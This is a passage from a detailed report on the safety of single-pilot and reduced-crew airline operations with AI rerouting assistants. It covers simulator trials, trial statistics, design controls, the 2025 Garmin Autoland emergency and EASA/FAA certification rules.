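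For three crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned two and a half hours, and the fire started 40 minutes later.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The researchers had not allowed coffee or food, which the captains said they would normally have used to stay awake. The captains also moved around less and made fewer calls so that they wouldn't wake their colleague. The two who flew alone for the full period reported high boredom as well.

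These results are worrying because the tired captain is the one who has to catch the assistant's mismatches. But no crew flew the same morning with both pilots awake, so the trial can't separate the effect of being alone from the effects of an early start and a short night. And with only five captains, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

The next table gives the average time from the fire warning to each action.

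| Action | Rest ended as planned (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Push the fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Clear the warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Rutten and colleagues found no discernible difference in the first three actions. The gap in the last action, clearing the warning, came largely from a single crew that took 11 minutes, and this action isn't urgent.

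The times leave out an important problem, because a response can be fast even when the pilots no longer cross-check each other. One of the three first officers whose rest had ended early did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both pilots' tasks and checked the work alone.

The test was also fairly gentle. The first officers with usable sleep data had slept for an average of 38 minutes and woke from light sleep about four minutes before the fire. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably have affected them more.

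Crews whose rest was interrupted said it took longer to work as a team again, partly because the first officer had just woken up and had missed what happened. One captain slowed down to give the first officer time to recover. In their final report, Rutten and colleagues point out that the crews had no set procedure for the handover briefing, so a good procedure might reduce the difficulty.

### Trials of cockpit assistants

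Neither EASA experiment included a collaborative AI assistant. The pilots had the normal automation of a modern Airbus, and several of the A350 pilots said they would have liked a system that suggested diversion airports. The experiments therefore help show what a crew loses when one pilot rests, but not how much of that an assistant would restore or what new mismatches it would create.

The HAIKU project tested its assistant for startled single pilots. *FOCUS* describes how the assistant directs the pilot's attention and slowly brightens and dims the cockpit lights to pace the pilot's breathing. Five professional pilots tried it in an A320 simulator, in two scenarios meant to startle and surprise them, and considered it a valuable addition to the cockpit.

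This feedback is useful to designers, but the evaluation was qualitative, and approval from five pilots doesn't show that they recovered faster. A stronger trial would have some pilots face the same events without the assistant and time how long each group took to find the crucial instrument. The timing would need to be precise, because startle usually disrupts a pilot's thinking for only about 20 seconds, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*.

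That paper also covers HAIKU's rerouting and control-tower assistants, which the project built as prototypes for simulations with licensed pilots and controllers. It applies a list of 165 design requirements to the three assistants and concludes that the design teams find the list acceptable. This test doesn't measure whether pilots noticed the assistants' mistakes.

NASA's earlier work included the comparison that the EASA experiments lacked. *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator study by Lachter and colleagues in which pilots handled abnormal situations. On some flights, two pilots sat side by side. On others, one was in the cockpit and the other at a ground station, with or without software to help them work together. The pilots preferred sitting together, but their flying performance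 did not differ significantly between the arrangements. Because the partner on the ground was a person, the study is only indirect evidence about AI.

NASA has also tested software that ranks possible routes and airports for a dispatcher on the ground. Participants thought it reduced their workload and gave them a good picture of the situation. Xu and colleagues counted 13 publications reporting experiments on single-pilot operations. They criticise this research for covering too few emergencies, using existing cockpits or crude prototypes, and measuring workload in ways that make the results hard to compare.

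More recent NASA-funded work has focused on proving that the software meets its requirements. Neogi and colleagues describe a project led by Collins Aerospace on an autonomous co-pilot that learns when a pilot wants to hear about a doubtful sensor. The team trained it over 50 trials with scripted responses in place of a real pilot, and its learned preferences settled after about 35. The team then proved that the resulting system met each requirement. But this kind of test can't reveal an intent mismatch, because scripted responses don't capture a pilot's expectations. NASA was also running simulator studies of pilots and air-taxi automation in 2025 to collect safety data.

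Better instruments could help future trials. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) reports software that told startle and surprise apart with a mean accuracy of up to 85.7%. Researchers could learn more from such software than from asking pilots afterward how they felt, although even at that accuracy it would be wrong about one event in seven. It also couldn't detect a mismatch that the pilot never noticed.

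### What a small trial can show

Suppose 20 pilots each face the southern route once, and all of them notice it in time. This sounds reassuring, but a fairly high failure rate could still produce 20 successes by luck. If *p* is the true chance that a pilot fails, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A common convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. With 20 runs, rates up to about 14% are not ruled out.

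| Runs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

For 20 runs or more, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,740 runs if there is one failure. The runs also have to be independent. Five pilots who each fly four times provide less evidence than 20 pilots who each fly once, because a pilot's habits carry over from one flight to the next.

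Comparing crew sizes also takes many runs. In the invented event tree, a lone pilot misses 10% of dangerous mismatches, and a crew of two moderately dependent pilots misses about 2.3%. A trial would need about 150 runs with each crew size for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If each pilot took part only once, the trial would need 450 pilots, while the A320 team recruited ten in ten months.

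Small trials are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If a mismatch would affect one pilot in four, a trial with nine crews has a 92% chance of revealing it at least once. If it would affect only one in 100, the chance falls to about 9%. A team can use a small trial early on to find and fix the worst parts of a design, as long as it doesn't later present a clean result as proof that rare failures won't happen.

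### When no difference is not equivalence

The engine-fire result is easy to overstate because the trial was small. Crews whose rest was interrupted took an average of 0.1 minutes (six seconds) longer to push the fire button. Rutten and colleagues did no significance tests because they had so few crews. A rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 minutes faster to 1.3 minutes slower. The trial found no clear difference, but it can't rule out a delay of more than a minute.

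To show equivalence, a team first has to decide how large a difference would matter. Suppose engineers and pilots agree that a delay of up to 15 seconds is acceptable. The team then has to collect enough data to rule out a longer delay. If times varied as much as they did in the A320 trial, the team would need roughly 36 crews in each group for an 80% chance of ruling it out, even if interrupted rest caused no delay at all.

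The same caution applies to NASA's comparison of pilots sitting together and apart. According to Xu and colleagues, the researchers concluded that separation mattered less than expected. A non-significant result supports that conclusion only if the study was large enough to detect a difference that would matter.

### Simulators, flight trials and silent operation

Simulators are the best place to measure what pilots miss, because a team can create dangerous mismatches safely and repeat them exactly. But it is hard to make a simulator as stressful as a real emergency, and Rutten and colleagues are unsure whether more stress would sharpen pilots' attention or overwhelm them. Simulators also can't reproduce weeks of routine use, during which a pilot may gradually stop checking the assistant.

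Flight trials add real weather data, radio traffic, turbulence and delays. They could show, for example, that the assistant's weather information is often older than its designers assumed. A flight trial can't fully reproduce flying alone, because a second pilot has to stay ready to take over. The team also can't deliberately lead a pilot toward a storm. One A350 pilot suggested trying extended minimum-crew operations first over the North Atlantic, where controllers can send clearances as text and all the pilots are professionals.

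In silent operation, the assistant runs on ordinary two-pilot flights but can't control the aircraft or show the crew its plans. Engineers compare the routes it would have chosen with the routes the crew flew. This can produce far more data than a simulator. With the invented rates from the event tree, in one year 20 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would generate 6,000 reroutes and about 60 mismatches.

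Those 60 would be hard to find, because a crew's own route isn't always the one they would expect from an assistant. Engineers would have to ask some of the crews what they would have expected, and could then replay the mismatched routes against the weather that developed to see which were dangerous. If only 1 in 100 were, a year might not produce any examples. Pilots also never see the assistant's plan during silent operation, so the team would still need the simulator to estimate what they would miss, which is the last input in the tree.

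## Reducing the risk through design, procedures and limits

When a trial shows that pilots miss a dangerous mismatch, the team has to change the assistant, the operation or the training. Safety engineers usually prefer controls that don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so they first try to remove the hazard through design, then add warnings, and rely on training last.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

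The strongest control is to take away the assistant's power to act. The rerouting assistant would still propose routes, but the pilot would enter them in the flight computer. The aircraft could no longer turn after 30 seconds of silence, switch to the other side of a storm, or steer back to the assistant's route after the pilot had selected a heading. De Boer and Dekker found that surprises tend to arise when automation acts without an immediately preceding command, and this control removes that condition.

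Limiting the assistant to advice also has drawbacks. A lone pilot who enters every route by hand has more to do, and may mistype a waypoint with nobody to catch it. Advice can still mislead, as Swedish controllers found with a tool that only predicts conflicts. And an assistant that can't act can't take over if the pilot collapses.

Limiting the assistant's actions keeps more of its benefits. Designers could forbid it from changing which side of a storm the aircraft passes, flying more than 40 nautical miles from the planned route, or using the fuel reserve. Because these limits apply whatever the assistant is trying to achieve, they are useful when it reads an instruction too broadly or has priorities that nobody wrote down.

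An airline can limit the operation too. Under the manufacturers' proposals for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), which Rutten and colleagues describe, a pilot can't begin a rest if the crew foresee weather that would cut it short. While one pilot rests, the other may fly a routine detour or one that both agreed on beforehand, but may have to wake the resting pilot for anything more complicated. The airline could similarly let the assistant fly only detours that both pilots had approved.

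Limits create a new hazard. An assistant that reaches its limit stops helping just when the weather is worse than the plan allowed for, and the pilot may not notice. The assistant therefore has to warn the pilot early and have a safe action ready.

Requiring consent addresses confusion over who has authority, but pilots may come to give consent by habit. At the invented rates from the event tree, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would approve 80 reroutes a year and meet a dangerous mismatch about once in 125 years, so pressing "accept" without looking would almost always turn out fine. EASA has a similar worry about pilots who approve suggested radio frequencies. Designers could have the system ask for consent only when a change affects what the pilot or the controller expects, and could make the pilot choose "north" or "south" instead of pressing the same button each time. This seems likely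 to help, but the team would have to test it.

### Helping the pilot notice

An assistant can also show what it is about to do. A message such as "Turning left in two minutes to rejoin the original route" would address mismatches over timing and give the pilot a warning that the first design left out. The best evidence for this control is the French simulator study in which every pilot responded correctly once the researchers added cues about the conflict with the automation. The Asiana crash is evidence against it, since the display was correct and three pilots missed it.

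Messages also take up attention. Rutten and colleagues expect eMCO aircraft to avoid other traffic automatically, but warn that even a correct manoeuvre could surprise a lone pilot and interrupt a task. They want the aircraft's systems to help the pilot understand the manoeuvre and resume the task.

An independent monitor could catch some of what the pilot misses. Pechlivanis and colleagues describe AI copilots that flag inconsistencies between the state of the aircraft and the pilot's intent. Such a monitor would need a record of the route the pilot had accepted and its own source of weather data. If the monitor shared the assistant's data, it would confirm the assistant's mistakes, and the pilot might then check less carefully.

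False alarms are harder to avoid. The event tree has 100,000 reroutes per million flight hours, 10 of them with a dangerous mismatch. A monitor that catches 99% of those mismatches and wrongly flags 1% of the other reroutes would give about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. A pilot would hear an alert roughly every 1,000 hours, which is tolerable, but about 99 in 100 would be false. With 20 such monitors in the cockpit, a pilot would hear an alert every 50 hours and could reasonably learn to dismiss them.

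Training can correct a false belief about the assistant, such as the belief that selecting a heading switches it off for good. Pechlivanis and colleagues propose simulator sessions in which the AI gives late, incomplete or contradictory advice and the pilot has to settle the disagreement under time pressure. This is sensible, but they don't test whether pilots trained this way catch more mismatches. One of the Asiana pilots had learned about the autothrottle trap from an instructor and still fell into it. Training also goes out of date when the supplier retrains the assistant, which could leave pilots confident in beliefs about it that are no longer true.

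### Three controls on the rerouting assistant

Suppose the team adopts the two requirements from its STPA and adds a simple program that compares the route with the aircraft's own radar.

| Control | Scenario it closes | Scenario that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant may not leave the cleared route until the pilot confirms the controller's approval or orders an immediate turn. | The assistant treats silence as consent and turns while the pilot is still calling the controller. | The pilot mishears the controller, or confirms by habit. |
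| The assistant may not change sides of a storm until the pilot accepts the change separately. | New weather data arrive, and the assistant switches to the south while the pilot is checking the fuel. | The pilot selects a heading and expects to keep it, but the assistant steers back to the northern route. |
| The program rejects a route that crosses a storm on the live radar, and alerts the pilot. | The assistant uses a 12-minute-old weather picture and flies toward a gap that has closed. | Heavy rain hides a second storm from the radar. |

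All three controls end with a request to the pilot. If the pilot has fallen asleep, nobody confirms the clearance, accepts a new route or answers the alert. Pilot inattention is therefore a common cause of failure for all three, and the operation needs some way to detect it and take over from the pilot.

### Noticing that the pilot is unfit

The EASA study found no sensor that detects incapacitation as well as a co-pilot does. In their report on single-pilot operations, Rutten and colleagues add that pilots are unlikely to accept intrusive equipment, which rules out recording heart or brain activity with electrodes. They also point out that European privacy law restricts the use of such personal data.

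Software could monitor for missing or illogical inputs instead. But a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time in cruise, so the software might need to prompt the pilot now and then, like the dead man's switch on a train.

If a pilot collapses at a random moment, the average wait for the next prompt is half the interval between prompts. To match a co-pilot's average detection time of 90 seconds, the prompts would have to come every three minutes, or 50 times in a rest period of two and a half hours. The pilot would probably start answering without thinking, and an impaired pilot might still be able to answer. A busy pilot might miss a prompt and wake a colleague unnecessarily.

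A cabin crew check every 15 minutes would find a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average. At 480 knots, the aircraft would have flown 60 nautical miles by then. But a conversation with a flight attendant might reveal confusion and would relieve the pilot's boredom. Rutten and colleagues doubt that a fixed list of questions would stay effective if repeated at every check.

### Waking the resting pilot

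In eMCO, the pilot who takes over has just woken up. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly, over up to 35 minutes. Pilots judge their own recovery poorly and may feel fit before they are.

Airlines already manage pilots' grogginess after sleep on a smaller scale. On two-pilot flights, EASA's guidance lets one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before that pilot may take control. An eMCO rest period would last two to two and a half hours, which gives the pilot more time to fall into deep sleep.

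An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles in 35 minutes. With another five minutes for a briefing, the lone pilot would have to wake the other one 320 nautical miles before the last safe point to turn away from a storm. In the earlier example, the assistant asked for the pilot's consent 40 nautical miles before that point and woke the resting pilot if nobody answered. The resting pilot would arrive far too late to help choose a route, so the assistant must be able to make the first turn safely without either pilot.

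An airline could set a rule for when to wake the resting pilot, for example whenever a forecast shows storms within 320 nautical miles and the crew have not agreed on a detour. This would help pilots like those in the A350 trial who said they would have waited longer in real life. It would also interrupt more rest periods, so the pilots might be more tired when they land.

A rule that keeps the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time is harder to enforce. Rutten and colleagues expect poor compliance in an emergency, especially when the woken pilot is the captain. They suggest the woken pilot first read a summary of what happened, and the two pilots hold a briefing once the urgent actions are complete and the grogginess has passed. For the rerouting assistant, the summary should show who accepted the current route, because the woken pilot might otherwise assume a colleague accepted it.

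Toilet breaks are also a problem. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in for the whole rest period, but healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between breaks on average. If the pilot can't wait for the resting colleague to recover, nobody fit to fly the aircraft is at the controls.

### Support from the ground

A partner on the ground is always awake. Xu and colleagues describe three possible roles for this person: a dispatcher who follows many flights, a "harbor pilot" who helps several aircraft take off from or approach an airport, and a ground pilot who works with one aircraft in trouble. NASA's concept covers four situations, depending on whether the flight is normal and whether the pilot is healthy. If the pilot is incapacitated, the ground operator takes over as captain and commands the aircraft's systems to land it.

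When NASA compared pilots sitting together and apart in a simulator, the pilots in the cockpit were able to complete their flights in every arrangement. When they were apart, they found the collaboration software helpful.

Other experiments in the review suggest how to staff a ground station. Brandt and colleagues found that operators who had not been following a flight in detail could quickly understand its situation when the pilot asked for help. In a study by Ho and colleagues, dispatchers with prototype software supported several aircraft at once while handling events such as an airport closure. But Vu and colleagues concluded that anyone helping an aircraft in trouble should have no other duties.

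That conclusion affects the cost. In a hypothetical example, an airline has 100 single-pilot flights in the air, and each has a 1% chance of needing a dedicated ground pilot at any moment. Three ground pilots on duty would be too few about 2% of the time. This assumes that the emergencies are unrelated, but a line of storms could make ten flights need a ground pilot at once.

Distance also creates new mismatches. A ground pilot can't see a colleague's hands, so the two may be unsure who is flying or whether one of them has entered a command. Ground support depends on a working data link. Xu and colleagues found that researchers had not settled who should have the final say, or how a ground operator would know when to take over.

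### The first emergency use of Autoland

Some small aircraft can already land without a pilot's help. Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, makes radio calls, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It follows fixed rules, without negotiation. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency.

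On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. At 23,000 feet the cabin rapidly lost pressure and the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks, according to a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, quoted in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. The low pressure triggered an automatic emergency descent. *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, published by AvBrief, reports that the system descends to 15,000 feet and then starts Autoland if the pilots don't intervene. The aircraft headed for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

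A synthetic voice on the radio announced "pilot incapacitation" and an emergency landing in 19 minutes, although neither pilot was incapacitated. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot flying nearby, told Thurber he heard the automatic messages on the emergency frequency, and then a pilot who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask and reported a loss of cabin pressure.

Another pilot in the area recorded some of these calls. Niles concludes in *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* that the crew could not leave the emergency frequency while Autoland was engaged. The Air Current reports that someone else in the recording tells the crew they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The tower controller assumed the King Air had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and told another pilot to hold.

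The crew could have switched Autoland off. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they left it on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, they didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the system was "all-or-nothing". They monitored it, tried to communicate and were ready to take over. This is their employer's explanation, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account. The aircraft landed safely.

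Autoland worked as its designers intended, but it gave controllers false information and kept two capable pilots off the normal frequencies. The Air Current explains that Garmin had designed it for a crew that couldn't act, and had worried about frantic passengers touching the controls. The flight manual limits Autoland's use to pilot incapacitation. It doesn't mention that the system can't abandon a landing and try again (a go-around), which a pilot monitoring it would want to know.

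In *He Says, She Says*, flight instructors Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about the crew's decision. Joe Casey has run thousands of depressurisation exercises and finds that the best pilots take the controls first, while the worst start by pushing buttons. Deanna Casey defends the decision but expects future training to encourage pilots to switch Autoland off and choose their own airport. Their disagreement suggests that airlines should write a procedure for conscious pilots before installing such a system.

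The landing is weak evidence that automation could replace a second pilot in an airliner. The FAA accepted a lower standard of reliability for Autoland than it requires of airliners' automatic landing systems, because an aircraft with nobody able to fly it would probably crash anyway. An airline that chose to fly with one pilot could not use that argument. Under the 1% rule's arithmetic, removing the second pilot could raise the risk from incapacitation 1,000-fold. To offset this, the automation would have to detect the incapacitation and land safely in all but one case in 1,000. Showing this from experience alone would take about 3,000 emergencies without a failure. Autoland has handled one emergency, and two healthy pilots were watching it.

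### Rechecking the hazard list

Each control changes who does what, so the team has to review its hazard list after adding one. It's best to add controls one at a time, because a team that adds three together may not be able to tell which one caused a new problem. After each addition, the team can work through these steps:

1. **Update the task table and the control diagram.** A "confirm clearance" button, for example, adds a command from the pilot to the assistant.
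2. **Look for unsafe uses of each new command.** The pilot might confirm too early, too late, for the wrong route or not at all.
3. **Ask pilots what they now expect.** After a few months with the radar program, they may expect it to catch every bad route and look at the radar less.
4. **Look for common causes.** Two controls may share a weather feed, a power supply or a tired pilot.
5. **Estimate the risk again and repeat the simulator tests.** The tests should include scenarios that the earlier design passed.

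Suppose the northern route closes while the radio frequency is too busy for the pilot to reach the controller. The rule about clearances and the rule about changing sides would both keep the aircraft flying toward the storm. Each rule was reasonable when the team assessed it separately. The pilot can still order an immediate turn, but might not think of it in time while focused on calling the controller.

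The team might therefore keep the fallback from its STPA, an automatic turn away from the storm. The team would then have to decide whether the collision-avoidance system can override that turn, and check what the pilot expects when the two systems disagree. If every round of checking shows that another control is needed, the team should consider going back to an assistant that only proposes routes.

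## Making and judging the safety case before approval

Once the team has settled on a design and its limits, it has to convince the authorities who can refuse approval with a safety case, which is a written argument with supporting evidence. The review is split between authorities. The manufacturer shows the FAA or EASA that the aircraft is safe with a stated minimum crew. The airline then shows its own regulator that it can operate the aircraft safely with its pilots, procedures and routes. An intent mismatch can go unexamined in both cases, because the manufacturer decides how the assistant behaves and the airline decides much of what pilots learn to expect from it.

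### What the binding rules require

The first three rules in the table are FAA rules for large airliners, and EASA's certification specifications use the same numbers.

| Rule | What the applicant must show | What it can miss about a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum crew (25.1523) | The crew is large enough for safe operation, given the workload, the controls and the kind of flying. | A mismatch that nobody notices adds no workload. |
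| Crew interface and error (25.1302) | The equipment behaves predictably and lets the crew intervene and manage their errors. | The rule doesn't define how closely pilots must be able to predict a plan that changes with the weather. |
| System safety (25.1309) | The equipment works as intended, and the worst failure conditions are the rarest. | A safe route that the pilot didn't expect is not a failure. |
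| Operating rules | The airline has enough qualified pilots, with suitable training and procedures. | Pilots' expectations may change after training. |

Under the minimum-crew rule, evaluators consider six kinds of work: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. A pilot may find all six easy and still not know that the aircraft has turned south. The rule's list of workload factors also includes incapacitation, but only where the operating rules require at least two pilots. If lawmakers allowed single-pilot airline flights, that factor would no longer apply to them, even though incapacitation would be most dangerous with only one pilot. Regulators would presumably replace it, but an applicant should address incapacitation anyway.

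The crew-interface rule comes closest to covering a mismatch. A manufacturer would struggle to defend an assistant that treats 30 seconds of silence as consent. The switch to the southern route is harder to judge. The manufacturer could argue that the assistant is predictable because it always picks the shortest route clear of storms, but a pilot can't tell which route that is without the assistant's weather data. The manufacturer and the authority should agree early on what pilots must be able to predict, such as the side of the storm and the time of the next turn. They should then test whether pilots with ordinary airline training can predict it, since the company's own test pilots know the software too well.

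The system safety rule fully covers a failed weather receiver, but it covers an intent mismatch mainly through the manufacturer's assumptions about how the crew will respond.

Operating rules cover training and crew numbers, but the European rules contain little about handovers. Rutten and colleagues found no rule or guidance on briefings between relief crews. The guidance on short rests in the seat calls for an adequate briefing but doesn't specify its contents. An airline could therefore follow the guidance without ensuring that a woken pilot learns who chose the current route.

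None of these rules requires anyone to compare how often a single pilot and a two-pilot crew would miss the same mismatch. For a smaller crew, the need for that comparison has to come from the requirement for an equivalent level of safety, and the applicant will probably have to propose how to make it.

### Guidance and proposals on AI

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for "learned" AI, which engineers train before installation and then leave unchanged. It treats "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service and may need new regulations, as a research topic.

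Even for learned AI, engineers cannot produce all the usual evidence. They normally trace every low-level software requirement back to something the aircraft has to do, but they cannot do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The FAA acknowledges that its software guidance is inadequate for this reason, and that an FMEA may not identify the ways such a system could misbehave. It suggests testing extensively, starting with lower-risk uses, and settling the details project by project. In 2025 it added its framework for aircraft automation, with the four categories of task.

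Because the FAA treats most problems between people and automation as human factors questions, an intent mismatch falls under the crew-interface rule. Retraining the AI probably counts as a risk specific to AI, so an applicant should cover it separately.

EASA is writing new rules in response to the EU's AI Act. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA says its aim is to maintain the current level of safety while allowing innovation. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers Level 1 assistance and Level 2 human-AI teaming.

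EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on the second issue of the concept paper. In that issue, EASA wants designers of Level 2 systems to help the user and the machine share a picture of the situation. This would help when the assistant's weather data are older than the pilot's. But a pilot and an assistant could agree on where a storm is and still intend to pass it on different sides, so an applicant should show that the pilot also knows the assistant's plan.

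In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The question is useful for a lone pilot who is supposed to supervise an assistant while talking to a controller, though it has no legal force.

A second proposal will adapt the general standards to each area of aviation. According to the terms of reference, EASA intends to amend the regulations on aircraft design, airline operations and pilot licensing, among others. Airlines will therefore have to wait for the second proposal to learn how an AI assistant would affect their training and procedures.

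The proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) describes as the last in its current plan, covers Level 3 systems and more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning. It could matter for single-pilot operations because an assistant that works with the pilot at Level 2 would have to act without human oversight in the cockpit if that pilot collapsed. The applicant would therefore need evidence for both levels and for the change between them.

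Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard on machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)). The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a separate draft report on human factors. A manufacturer that followed ED-324 might therefore have good evidence about how it developed its model but little about what pilots expect the model to do.

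| Document | Status in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing certification and operating rules | In force | Yes |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | No |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | No |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | No |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not responded to them by September | No |
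| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026; still to come in September | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | No |

An applicant who follows the proposals now may have to redo some work when the final texts appear. Waiting is also risky, because a team can't easily add evidence about data and training after it has built the model. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions between authorities and applicants, which would help with both problems.

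### One line of the safety case

For each hazard, a reviewer should be able to see the evidence, the assumptions behind it, who is responsible and how much risk remains. The table shows this information for one hazard of the rerouting assistant, after the team has added its rules on clearances and on changing sides. All the details are invented.

| Entry | What to record | Rerouting assistant |
|---|---|---|
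| Hazard | What the pilot expects, and what could happen instead | A lone pilot expects to have clearance for the new route, but the aircraft turns south when the controller has approved only the north. |
| Severity | The worst credible effect | Hazardous, if the collision-avoidance system works |
| Controls | What prevents or corrects the problem | The assistant can't turn until the pilot accepts the new side and confirms the clearance. |
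| Evidence | Results, with the software version and crew size | Version 4.2 made no unconfirmed turns in 300 software tests. In a simulator, 2 of 40 lone pilots confirmed the southern route without clearance. |
| Assumptions | What has to remain true | The assistant proposes a change of side once per 1,000 flight hours. One wrong turn in 1,000 brings the aircraft dangerously close to another. |
| Owner | The person who must act if something changes | A named safety manager at the airline, with a named contact at the manufacturer |
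| Remaining risk | The estimate, its range and who accepted it | 0.05 to 0.15 per million flight hours; not yet accepted |

The lower estimate uses the 5% of pilots who made the mistake in the simulator:

1/1,000 × 5% × 1/1,000 = 0.05 per million flight hours

With 40 pilots, the true share could be as high as about 15%, which gives the upper estimate of 0.15 per million. The limit for a hazardous failure condition is 0.1 per million, so the design would meet it at the observed rate but not at the upper estimate. The manager could ask for more simulator runs or send the design back for changes. For instance, if the assistant received the controller's clearance by datalink, it could compare the approved route with its own, and the pilot's confirmation would no longer be the only check.

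The airline can use this estimate in its own SRM, but the manufacturer can't use it to satisfy the system safety rule because the FAA doesn't accept probabilities for crew errors.

A reviewer who has little time could pick a few serious hazards and follow each one back to the original test records. Some signs of a weak case are visible even sooner:

- The evidence comes from two-pilot crews or an older software version.
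- The only control is that "the pilot will monitor", and nobody has measured what pilots miss.
- Several hazards rely on the same safeguard, but the team analysed each one as if the safeguard were always available.
- The owner is "the crew" or a whole department.
- A small trial without failures appears as proof that failures are rare.
- The analysis never led to a change in the design.

The last sign isn't conclusive, since a team may have started with a good design. But if a team analyzes a new assistant and finds nothing to fix, the analysis probably wasn't thorough.

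### The 2025 verdict on extended minimum-crew operations

The EASA-commissioned study is the most thorough public assessment so far of a reduced crew. In their final report of June 2025, Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety for eMCO "can currently not be demonstrated". Their conclusion is about what can be proved, and they had no way to calculate how many accidents eMCO would cause.

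Their three main reasons concerned incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia. Nothing they examined could replace a co-pilot for detecting incapacitation or for cross-checking, and they could not determine what a pilot who has just woken up can safely do or decide. They added that automation did not yet make up for the missing pilot when the remaining pilot had to handle a system failure alone.

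Part of the problem was missing data. Manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, but did not say what those systems would consist of or what they could detect. They also gave no details of the displays that would support the briefings before and after a rest.

The manufacturers had opportunities to supply this information. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) reports that Airbus, Dassault and Embraer all joined the project's consultation group. Neither report explains why the details are missing. The systems may have been unfinished or commercially sensitive, but an authority can't give credit for a safeguard if all it has is the name.

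The report gives the view of the Dutch and German research centres and doesn't legally bind EASA. A future applicant could still overturn its conclusion with better evidence.

### Replies from manufacturers and pilot unions

According to Rutten and colleagues, manufacturers hold that cockpit automation is already good enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of cruise, given some new systems, procedures and training. The manufacturers' best reply to the verdict is that nobody has yet tested the aircraft they intend to build. The study had no details of the new systems, so it shows a lack of evidence more than a danger.

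They could also point out that the rules already let one pilot nap in the seat on a two-pilot flight while the other flies alone. Rutten and colleagues accept that the risk of having to wake a pilot early is similar for a nap and an eMCO segment. But an eMCO segment can last two and a half hours, far longer than a nap. If both pilots rested that long in turn, the flight would have only one pilot on duty for a total of five hours.

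Better rest may be the manufacturers' most promising argument for eMCO. A pilot who has slept for two hours in cruise might make fewer mistakes during the landing, when mistakes are most dangerous. Rutten and colleagues agree that eMCO would give pilots more chances to rest, but could not establish whether pilots would be less tired.

The proposal promises an equivalent overall level of safety, with new safeguards compensating for the missing pilot, but Rutten and colleagues based their verdict partly on some situations where equivalence can't be demonstrated. A manufacturer could argue that a safer landing makes up for a riskier cruise. That argument is reasonable in principle, but it would require measuring both effects, and the trials so far have measured neither.

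Pilot unions oppose reducing the crew, but they largely agree with the study's evidence, as ALPA did on detecting incapacitation. Their strongest argument is that whatever evidence an applicant provides, it can show equivalence only for the tasks and emergencies somebody has listed, while part of a second pilot's value is handling problems nobody foresaw.

Research on accidents in which crews prevented a worse outcome supports this argument. Taken to its limit, though, the argument would rule out any crew reduction, however good the technology, because nobody can test for every unforeseen problem. The same argument could have been made for keeping flight engineers and navigators on airliners, since they also solved unexpected problems. A more workable standard would require trials with surprises that the applicant didn't choose, and compare the results with those of today's crews.

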